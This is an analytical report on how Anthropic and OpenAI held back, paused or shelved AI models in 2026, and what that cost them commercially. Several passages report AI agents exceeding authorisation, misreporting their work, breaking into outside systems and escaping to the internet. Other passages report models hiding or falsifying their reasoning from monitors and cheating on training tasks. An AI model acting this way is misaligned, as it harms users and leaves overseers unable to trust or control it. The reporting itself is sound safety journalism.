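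Competitors at least thought strict safeguards were a weakness. Amodei says rivals sometimes cite Anthropic's strict biology safeguards as an argument against buying from it, which they would have little reason to do if no customer cared.

### What the four months cost

Amodei gave his estimate in a post on X on 21 October 2026. He was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had criticised Anthropic's response to a controversy over its proposed AI safety law. Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially but made AI safer. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him on the Mythos delay: "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

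Amodei gave no dollar figure, and the size of the lead is disputed. The technology writer Ramez Naam put Mythos on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. According to TheZvi's *Claude Mythos #3*, Naam found that Claude had gone from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that the analysis was meaningful, while TheZvi thought the comparison was sound. If Naam is right, Anthropic had a smaller lead to lose than Amodei's phrase suggests. But his comparison could only include models with known scores, and OpenAI may have had a better or worse model in development.

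The length of the delay is also uncertain, but it was probably between two and four months. Amodei counts from February, when Anthropic first had the model. But even a harmless model needs testing and preparation before it goes on sale, so Anthropic is unlikely to have released Mythos that month. If Anthropic would otherwise have released it on the day it announced Mythos Preview, the safeguards delayed the release by about two months.

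Lost sales would be the most direct measure of cost, but Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly. Its announced run-rate rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May, before any Mythos-class model was on general sale. Recognised revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, although the public could buy Fable 5 for only about three days of the second quarter. Apart from whatever the Glasswing partners paid, nearly all of that revenue came from other models.

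Anthropic was short of chips, so selling Mythos would have meant taking some away from customers who were already paying for Opus. For example, a chip that earns $3 an hour running Opus would still earn $3 an hour running Mythos if Mythos needed three times as much computation per token and sold at three times the price. Selling Mythos might have earned Anthropic even more, but only if customers paid more for it, relative to its running costs, than they did for Opus, or if it attracted people who stayed and bought more later.

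Anthropic was still short of computing power in June, so it planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge separately for it until capacity grew. At Fable 5's list price of $10 per million input tokens, the input for the hundred-step agent run described earlier would cost $59.50, before any discount for reused computation. Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much. Many customers would have kept a cheaper model for everyday work even if Anthropic had offered them Mythos in April.

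Anthropic's own engineers could also use Mythos during the delay, which would have offset some of the lost lead.

In an essay on 30 November, Amodei claimed more broadly that Anthropic had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. TheZvi replied that the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced by circumstances. Mythos fits all three descriptions to some extent. Anthropic restricted a valuable model when no law or policy required it to, but it could not have supplied the model to everyone at the time.

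### One model and a whole product line

Anthropic could keep Mythos private because it had other products to sell. Customers still had Claude Code, and Anthropic released two better Opus models, 4.7 and 4.8, before Fable 5 came out. Programmers who had never used Mythos could see Claude improving and had no particular reason to switch to a competitor.

If Anthropic had stopped selling Claude for four months from mid-February, it would have lost about $4.7 billion in revenue even if sales had otherwise stayed flat, slightly more than its revenue for all of 2025. It would still have had to pay for its computers, and its customers would have needed another agent immediately.

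In a more realistic product-line pause, Anthropic would have kept selling its old models and released no new ones. Claude users would have spent those four months with Opus 4.6 while OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5. Some would have stayed, but Anthropic would have had to explain to each customer why its agent had stopped improving, which it never had to do while withholding Mythos.

The timing also made it easier for Anthropic to hold the model back. Demand exceeded its capacity in spring 2026, so it could replace a customer who left. A developer that held back its best model during the slower third quarter might have noticed the loss of customers much sooner.

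### Who filled the gap

Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8 filled much of the gap for everyday programming. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also came out nearly seven weeks before Fable 5, so programmers who wanted a stronger agent did not have to wait for Anthropic.

No model equally capable at hacking seems to have reached the general public that spring. Willison wrote in April that GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding security flaws and that OpenAI would soon have stronger models. But according to the Bloomberg report, OpenAI was also preparing to give its more advanced cybersecurity product only to selected partners. Both companies restricted access, though neither had promised the other to wait. Anthropic therefore lost less business than it would have if OpenAI had immediately sold an unrestricted equivalent.

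In June, Anthropic found in tests that GPT-5.5 could spot the same flaws as Fable 5. This is weak evidence that OpenAI had caught up, because the flaws in Amazon's report were simple enough for much weaker models to find. A fair comparison would need harder tasks, such as combining several unknown flaws to take control of a well-defended network.

On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. In October it said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. A competitor had nearly caught up in that one skill within about eight months of Anthropic first having Mythos and about six months of the partners getting access. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model and remove its safeguards.

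The partners therefore had around half a year to repair their software before attackers could download a comparable model. Whether that was long enough depends on how many of the 10,000 flaws they fixed. A longer delay by Anthropic would not have hindered GLM-5.3's developers unless they had learned from Claude's output.

Anthropic still withheld the most dangerous functions after June. It limited the next version, Mythos 5.1, to a small set of vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Programmers could buy nearly everything else the model did through Fable, so Anthropic gave up much less revenue than when the whole model was private.

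## OpenAI's pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's restraint in the summer and autumn of 2026 followed actual incidents, whereas Anthropic restricted Mythos because of what the model might do. In July, OpenAI agents being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The table lists what OpenAI held back over the next four months.

| What OpenAI held back | Dates in 2026 | Length |
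|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Probably from about 20 July | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Up to 39 days |
| GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking functions | From 3 September | No end date given |
| Training, testing and internal tool use with its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September | Successor came out after 50 days |

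### The summer pause

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and gets a reward when it succeeds. A coding agent trained this way runs code and uses tools, so it can do damage during training if it escapes its test environment.

On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs depended on, then checked its research jobs one by one before letting them resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, but gives no start date. If the pause began on 20 July, it ended by early August, and customers who might have worried about OpenAI falling behind learned of it about two weeks after it ended, too late to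 react.

OpenAI said the pause "did not halt all research". Some work continued under tighter controls, while OpenAI held back its largest planned run until smaller ones had tested the new safeguards. It restarted that run on 28 August but was still holding back some small experiments on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI said the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no amount. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If monitoring and research share the same chips, 120 hours of computing now yield 100 hours of research work, a loss of about 17 percent. Over a year, that is nearly nine weeks of lost work on the affected jobs, compared with two weeks for the pause. The figure varies widely between jobs, and OpenAI can buy more chips, but the lasting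 precautions may well delay its research more than the pause did.

None of this took a product away from customers. They still had GPT-5.6, and Codex was growing quickly.

### Releasing Astra with limits

While some of this work was on hold, OpenAI found that its next model, Astra, was unusually good at hacking. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, the highest in its safety framework. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached that level.

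Two days later, and 27 days after the first warning, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) calls "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but outsiders can't tell by how much without knowing the original schedule.

At first, only a small group of testers got Astra's advanced hacking functions. OpenAI planned to extend them to more people who defend computer systems, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else got a version trained to refuse such requests, with automatic monitors meant to catch any that got past the model. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

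OpenAI warned that the monitors might also stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks unrelated to security. When this happens, a Codex user may have to review the agent's action before it continues, but a task running through the API just stops. OpenAI did not estimate how often this would happen, but it accepted losing some paid use whenever an agent stops while its user is away.

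The evidence on Astra's behaviour was mixed. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. But the British government's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a different simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A model's behaviour can vary between tests, so OpenAI's description of Astra as its "most aligned model to date" should be treated with some caution.

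### The September pause

On 20 September, just over three weeks after the largest run restarted, an OpenAI research model in training that was supposed to have no internet access reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

In August OpenAI had set a stricter standard for its most serious alerts, under which staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Either the September alert was of this kind and staff missed the deadline by about two hours, or the system had given an agent's escape to the internet too low a priority.

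OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. This pause was broader than the summer one, which had mainly concerned reinforcement learning. As in the summer, customers could keep using the models on sale.

The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI disclosed this only on 23 October. Before resuming training, it had teams of agents try to break out of their research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet, and OpenAI says it repaired those flaws. It also barred its most advanced models from the internet during training.

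METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

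The September incident suggests that the first pause was too short, or that OpenAI spent it looking for weaknesses in the wrong places. Eleven days is very little time to secure a research system in which capable agents are finding new ways out. The monitors did raise the alarm quickly.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October, but dropped the release on 28 September because of internal test results (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Astra was a different model from the one that had reached the internet eight days earlier.

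Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised without checking first, and did not always report accurately what it had done. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model performed worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not name, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

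For example, a programmer might ask an agent to fix a shop's checkout page without changing the customer database. An agent with the first fault might change the database because that was the quickest way to make the page work. If it also had the second fault, it might then report that it had only edited the page, so the programmer would have no reason to check the database for damage.

According to Mint, the model had also improved by becoming less likely to get "lazy" when a task got hard. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. An agent that gives up when it lacks a password is annoying, but one that never gives up may look for the password somewhere it shouldn't. Customers who want to leave an agent working for hours are paying for persistence, so this safety problem came partly from trying to make a better product.

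### What customers could still buy

The decision came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where a new flagship coding model would have had a large audience. On the day of the conference, OpenAI (2026) updated the safety document for the existing GPT-6 Astra to describe "dots", always-on agents that run on that model. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* reports that OpenAI also upgraded its cheaper model, Sol, to GPT-6.1 at the event.

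GPT-6.1 Sol cost a fifth as much per token as GPT-6 Astra. Later prices and the changes Webtekno describes imply that Sol cost $2 per million input tokens and GPT-6 Astra cost $10. At those prices, the input tokens for the hundred-step agent run described earlier would cost $11.90 on Sol and $59.50 on GPT-6 Astra, before any discount for reused computation. Many customers who wanted a better deal that autumn could get one without GPT-6.1 Astra.

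The users most likely to miss the shelved model were those with long, difficult tasks. They could turn to Claude Opus 5.5 or, from mid-October, to Google's Gemini 4 models. OpenAI was already weak on such tasks. Hindustan Times reported in November that OpenAI's leading model still did worse on MirrorCode, a test of long tasks, than a model Anthropic had offered in July.

### The successor

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in place of GPT-6.1, which it had dropped. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Customers got an improved Astra two and a half to seven weeks later than planned, depending on when in October OpenAI would have released GPT-6.1.

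The new model was also cheaper, at $8 per million input tokens, a fifth less than GPT-6 Astra (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). According to OpenAI, it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

It is unclear whether the wait fixed the problem. According to the safety document for GPT-6.2, quoted in TheZvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers and users intend). But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. For instance, an agent that couldn't connect to a test database might report that it had finished a repair without mentioning that the repair was untested.

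This resembles one of Jain's two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 may have been much more honest than the shelved model and still a little less honest than GPT-6, which would make the release consistent with OpenAI's standard, but the published results don't allow that comparison. TheZvi is more pessimistic. He expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground.

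### OpenAI's revenue in the same months

Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI expects revenue of about $35 billion in calendar year 2026, up from $13 billion in 2025. That total includes the year's slower early months. In September, Axios reported an unconfirmed figure of nearly $70 billion, later corrected to about $50 billion, but both of those figures are annualized run-rates.

By a rough calculation, a run-rate of $50 billion fits OpenAI's revenue forecast better than one of $70 billion. OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter was $6.7 billion. If it took in $6 billion in the first quarter and $10 billion in the third, a fourth quarter at a $50 billion run-rate would add $12.5 billion and bring the year's total to $35.2 billion, almost exactly what OpenAI expects. At $70 billion, the fourth quarter would add $17.5 billion, for a total of about $40 billion. The higher figure makes more sense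 as a restatement using Anthropic's accounting method.

These numbers show no sign that the training pauses hurt sales. OpenAI's business revenue doubled in the third quarter, which included most of both pauses, although discounts helped. The quarter ended two days after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so any effect of that decision on sales would appear mostly in the fourth quarter, mixed with the effects of price cuts and new models from Anthropic and Google.

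OpenAI also had income that depended little on its best coding agent. Almost 100 million people paid at least $8 a month for ChatGPT, or more than $9 billion a year in total, and few would cancel because one model was several weeks late. But OpenAI was making large losses and needed investors' money. In November it was raising more at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so the pauses had not obviously frightened investors. It had also postponed its stock market listing until 2027, though Bloomberg does not connect this with the safety incidents.

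### Possible reasons for holding back

OpenAI attributes its decisions to safety. That explanation is most convincing for the training pauses, which delayed research and gave customers no immediate benefit. It also fits the release of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI sold despite its Critical hacking ability once it judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, whose conduct it trusted less.

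Fear of liability could have led to the same decisions. OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and some of those organisations might seek compensation. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AI developers would face "incredible" civil and criminal liability if their models caused damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. He was speaking generally and also called fears about AI a distraction, so his remark is not evidence of what OpenAI's managers thought.

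Investigations by Congress and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, gave OpenAI another reason to look careful. OpenAI mentioned neither investigations nor liability in its August and September statements about the pauses. This is weak evidence about its motives, since a company expecting lawsuits would be unlikely to cite them.

Customers' trust matters most in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product, even for someone with no interest in AI safety. If it deleted one large customer's records and denied having done so, OpenAI could lose more business than it would gain from an early launch. The shelving is therefore weaker evidence of commercial sacrifice than withholding a reliable agent that criminals could misuse would be, because most of the harm from such an agent would fall on people who weren't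 OpenAI's customers.

All these motives gave OpenAI reason to be cautious that autumn, but the public record doesn't show how much each one influenced the company. The training pauses are the best evidence that OpenAI cared about safety beyond the quality of its products, but it began both only after its agents had reached systems they should not have.

### The employees' warnings

A week after GPT-6.2 came out, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many people at the two companies doubted whether their most powerful internal models could ever be released safely. According to its more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, these models were far more capable than anything on sale, and researchers had found them difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests.

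One worry was that in reinforcement learning, a model rewarded for passing a test may find a way to cheat, and a more capable model finds more ways. Another concerned monitoring, which relies partly on reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works. The sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hid that reasoning or wrote a false version for the monitors. The GPT-6.2 safety document gives this some support, reporting that in some tests GPT-6.2 evaded such monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra had.

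The employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to keep future models inside the companies or stop training new ones. Several also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety and said their leaders no longer understood how serious the risks were.

The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show how common these views were. The companies did not dismiss the concerns. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Sam Altman had publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits. Anthropic's spokesperson said it might hold back "even when it costs us", but added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

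OpenAI's record supports that objection. The agent that reached the internet in September was a research model that no customer could buy. Keeping such a model private would prevent criminals from using it through ChatGPT or Codex, but OpenAI would still have to contain it while its staff trained and used it.

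## Anthropic's delayed training run, autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. The delay meant that Anthropic did not yet have to contain that model. By its own account, no incident forced the delay and no rival had promised to wait too. This is the clearest claim of unilateral restraint by any of the developers, although nearly all the evidence for it comes from Anthropic.

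### What Anthropic promised in September

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also cited the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

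Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous agents. He now thought an extra year or two spent studying current models could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Each developer would first give outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, to check whether it followed its own safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone and said the second needed the whole industry. Amodei called some forms of coordination "legally challenging", presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit output. He still wanted companies to start setting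 standards voluntarily while legislators worked on a law, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

In September, Anthropic promised unilaterally to admit outside evaluators, but not to slow down. Sam Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026). Admitting evaluators cost less than a delay, but it exposed trade secrets. TheZvi writes that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly to protect its intellectual property. When METR reported in November on its work inside Anthropic, the company had redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

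### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic disclosed a training delay on 26 October, in the public version of its prospectus. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes the passage. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to protect its weights better against theft and had therefore put off the pretraining of a new frontier base model "for more than a month". (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a base model is what pretraining produces, before further training turns it into a product.)

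In the same part of the prospectus, Anthropic warns that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Companies that sell shares have to list their risks, and their lawyers usually include remote ones, so the warning is weak evidence of how much Anthropic expected to lose. The statement about the delay is better evidence, because a company can be sued over a false statement of fact in a prospectus. Tech Trenches, which distrusts nearly everything else Anthropic says about safety, accepts for this reason that the company did move something.

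Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on a partisan site, reports that Anthropic also told investors it needed a continuous, overlapping schedule of releases to stay at the frontier. Overlapping schedules let a company postpone one model and keep selling new versions of others. But if each base model supports several later products, a late start may eventually delay them all.

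### The essay of 30 November

Eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described what Anthropic had already done on its own. The company had delayed pretraining "by at least six weeks, from November to January", mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the main passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

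A good reason to finish the security work before pretraining starts is that the weights exist from the first day of the run and become more valuable as it continues. Someone who stole them near the end could run the model without Anthropic's filters or monitors, and the company could not take it back.

The essay describes several other restrictions, which news reports often confused with this one. For example, CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes the six weeks as a release delay, but the passages it quotes from the essay show that Anthropic was restricting releases separately.

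| What Anthropic held back | For how long |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| General release of new frontier models | Until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | No length given |
| Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | The first 14 days after training |

Anthropic also moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and said that more than 100 would follow, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. This could be a larger sacrifice than the delay, which may end in January, because researchers who change teams may stay there for years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report, adds that the company found and fixed more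 than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is hard to tell whether that number is reassuring without knowing how serious the issues were.

Amodei said that no security or safety incident, or credible suspicion of one, had caused the training delay, which sets it apart from OpenAI's pauses. In July, however, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Those incidents may have made the company more cautious without directly causing the delay.

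Anthropic's published rules did not require it to wait either. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company commits to a delay only if it is clearly ahead or its rivals are demonstrably well protected, and Amodei wrote that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He said the company had recently decided to require a higher standard before training its next generation of models. Anthropic could relax that standard just as easily.

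### One delay or two

The prospectus and the essay probably describe the same delay. Both refer to pretraining and a new frontier model, and both give protecting the weights as a reason. The stated lengths, six weeks and "more than a month", are also consistent. Tech Trenches and Freedom Bunker treat the two statements as referring to one decision.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have confirmed this. The passage Tech Trenches quotes from the prospectus gives no dates, so Anthropic could have postponed one model in the early autumn and another in November. But two delays of about the same length within weeks of each other, both to protect weights, would be quite a coincidence, and Amodei would have had good reason to mention the first in an essay that lists his company's sacrifices.

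If there was only one delay, Anthropic had decided on it by 26 October, before the run was due to start. The essay then added the dates and a second purpose, alignment, and gave the length as at least six weeks instead of "more than a month". Anthropic may have extended the delay in the meantime or just described it more precisely.

On either of two possible schedules, less than half of the delay had passed when Amodei announced it. If the delay lasts exactly six weeks and ends in January, pretraining was originally due between 20 and 30 November, and Anthropic had been waiting for ten days at most by the day of the essay. If pretraining was instead planned for 1 November, it was already four weeks late, and a January start would make the delay almost nine weeks long.

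### Could Anthropic have invented the delay?

Nobody outside the company is known to have seen the original date, and Tech Trenches points out that outsiders won't see the day pretraining starts either. An ordinary delay would look the same to them as a deliberate one. One critic on X, quoted by Freedom Bunker, accused Anthropic of missing its deadline by six weeks and calling the result "heroic moral restraint". Late chips, unfinished data and other problems can delay large training runs, and Anthropic was short of chips for much of 2026.

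Readers of StanislavKrym's post discussed the possibility that Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and was about to spend a few weeks refining them anyway, so it would have little use for a new pretraining run before January. One reader replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, and another that Anthropic would be throwing away people's trust for a very minor gain. Both points are reasonable, but they are stronger arguments against an invented delay than against an exaggerated one, because few employees would risk their jobs to report that a real delay had hurt Anthropic less than the chief executive implied.

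Anthropic's embedded evaluators could help verify the delay. According to CyberScoop, METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture all have people inside the company, and Amodei's September essay calls such access the key to verifying any promise about pace. An evaluator with access to the training schedule from October and the computing records from January could quickly compare the two. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the prospectus is the best evidence of the delay.

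Another objection is that the delay, though real, may have less effect than its length suggests. It applied to one large run, while smaller-scale research continued. Researchers test most ideas on small models first, so six more weeks of experiments could improve the large run when it starts. If better methods reduce the computing it needs by 1 percent a week, a run that would have taken 100 days takes about 94, and the finished model is 36 days late instead of 42. Anthropic could also use the idle chips to serve customers or to refine models it had already trained.

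These savings would offset only part of the setback from the delay. Amodei's comparison was with the distance between competitors, and if Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would be nearly half of it. METR found that capability at Anthropic was improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times) on well-specified tasks, so six weeks in late 2026 may represent as much progress as three months did a year or two earlier. Anthropic has not published an estimate of how much the delay set it back.

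### Fable 5.2 and the hold on releases

On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations. They were its most powerful models so far and came out ten days before its shares began trading. Critics asked how the company could say it was holding models back while launching its best ones.

The training delay is compatible with these launches, because Anthropic had to train both models well before November. A six-week delay in pretraining affects what Anthropic sells months later, so it did not affect customers who bought Fable 5.2 that month. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing."

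The hold on general releases is harder to reconcile with the launch. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently" paused the release of new frontier models and delayed some launches because its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. The hold may have begun after 9 November, or Anthropic may have counted Fable 5.2 as an update to a model already on sale. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report, describes the autumn releases as updates. Either way, the hold had hardly been tested by the end of November, since few customers expect a second flagship model within three weeks of the first.

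If the hold continues into spring, it will cost Anthropic more than the training delay, because customers will be unable to buy finished models that they want. Amodei called the company's delays to commercial release and internal use "costly", but gave no figures for them either.

### Fourteen days, or ninety

Amodei's waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research to make future models more capable. It can still use the model for alignment, security and other safety work. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the company may lengthen the wait.

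He wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait much longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. He compares the wait to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic accepts 14 days unilaterally, but any longer wait depends on a law that would also bind its American rivals.

Anthropic probably loses little from the short wait. If a new model lets researchers do 20 percent more work per day than the previous one, they lose the equivalent of 2.8 days' work by using the old model for 14 days. They would lose 12 days' work in a 60-day wait and 18 in a 90-day wait. The loss grows if each model is a bigger improvement on the last, which is also when the wait would matter most for safety.

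*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests both waits in a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, which studies how quickly AI might improve itself. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by about four months. The effect is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. These figures come from a simulation of something that has never happened, but both delays are far shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September.

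Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher. The Swedish mathematician supposes that people will lose control after six more generations of Claude, so delaying each by 14 days would give humanity 84 more days. He thinks a company that believes its work could destroy the world should accept any delay it can, whatever its rivals do, and that the obvious alternative is to stop building such systems. Amodei argues in his essay that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes Anthropic can build it safely. He adds that the company would stop if it no longer believed that.

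Enforcement is another weakness. Tech Trenches objects that the essay doesn't say who will check the 14 days or record which research used the new model. The safety exemption is also difficult to apply. A team that uses the new model to find out why an agent cheats on its training tasks makes the agent more honest, but also improves the product. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases. He also writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and Tech Trenches thinks this applies to his own rule.

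Anthropic's lobbying makes its support for a strict law less certain. Tech Trenches notes that Politico reported in October on a draft bill the company had been promoting in Congress. The bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of very large damage or many casualties. It would also have overridden some state rules. After criticism, an Anthropic policy official said the company would revise the provision on state rules, and Amodei wrote in his November essay that states should be free to go further than federal law. His proposed waiting period still had no bill or sponsor.

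### A listed company

By 30 November Anthropic also had shareholders who could sell at any time. Its market value had reached $2 trillion on the first day of trading and had since fallen to around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News. The previous week the shares had briefly dropped below their $83 offering price.

Those shareholders have little formal power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board and that a company owned by the founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. This makes it easier for them than for directors of an ordinary company to defend a safety delay that reduces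 profits.

A falling share price can still put pressure on them. Employees who own shares lose money and may leave, and raising more money becomes more expensive for a company that has promised suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars. If the prospectus and the essay describe the same delay, Anthropic decided to delay the training run before the listing. January will be the first time it has to decide whether to extend the delay while investors watch the share price every day.

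Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent on the day of the essay. Reuters reported a gain of about 8 percent in early trading, to $98.85. The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. Funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the essay, and other traders had reason to buy earlier and sell to them. The gain is therefore not clear evidence that investors approved of the delay, or even that they didn't mind it. Tech Trenches concedes that it can't separate the effect of the index change from that of the essay.

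Even without the index purchases, the share price would be a poor measure of what the delay cost. Investors could have read about a delay of more than a month in the October prospectus. If Anthropic lost the equivalent of six weeks' revenue at its third-quarter rate, the loss would be about $7.8 billion, or 0.6 percent of a $1.3 trillion valuation. The shares had recently moved by tens of percent, so a drop of that size could be indistinguishable from an ordinary day's movement.

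### What the rivals did

Google and OpenAI did not suspend their launches to match Anthropic's delay. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November, when Google introduced Gemini 4 Neon and said that it ranked first on an index of coding agents run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. These releases don't show that either company sped up to exploit the delay, because the work behind all of them began long before Amodei's second essay.

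It is too early to say which competitor's model customers will use in place of the one Anthropic postponed, because they won't notice its absence until it would have gone on sale. Anthropic may have lost less ground to OpenAI than to Google, since OpenAI also lost weeks of training time to its own pauses that year and Google announced no comparable pause.

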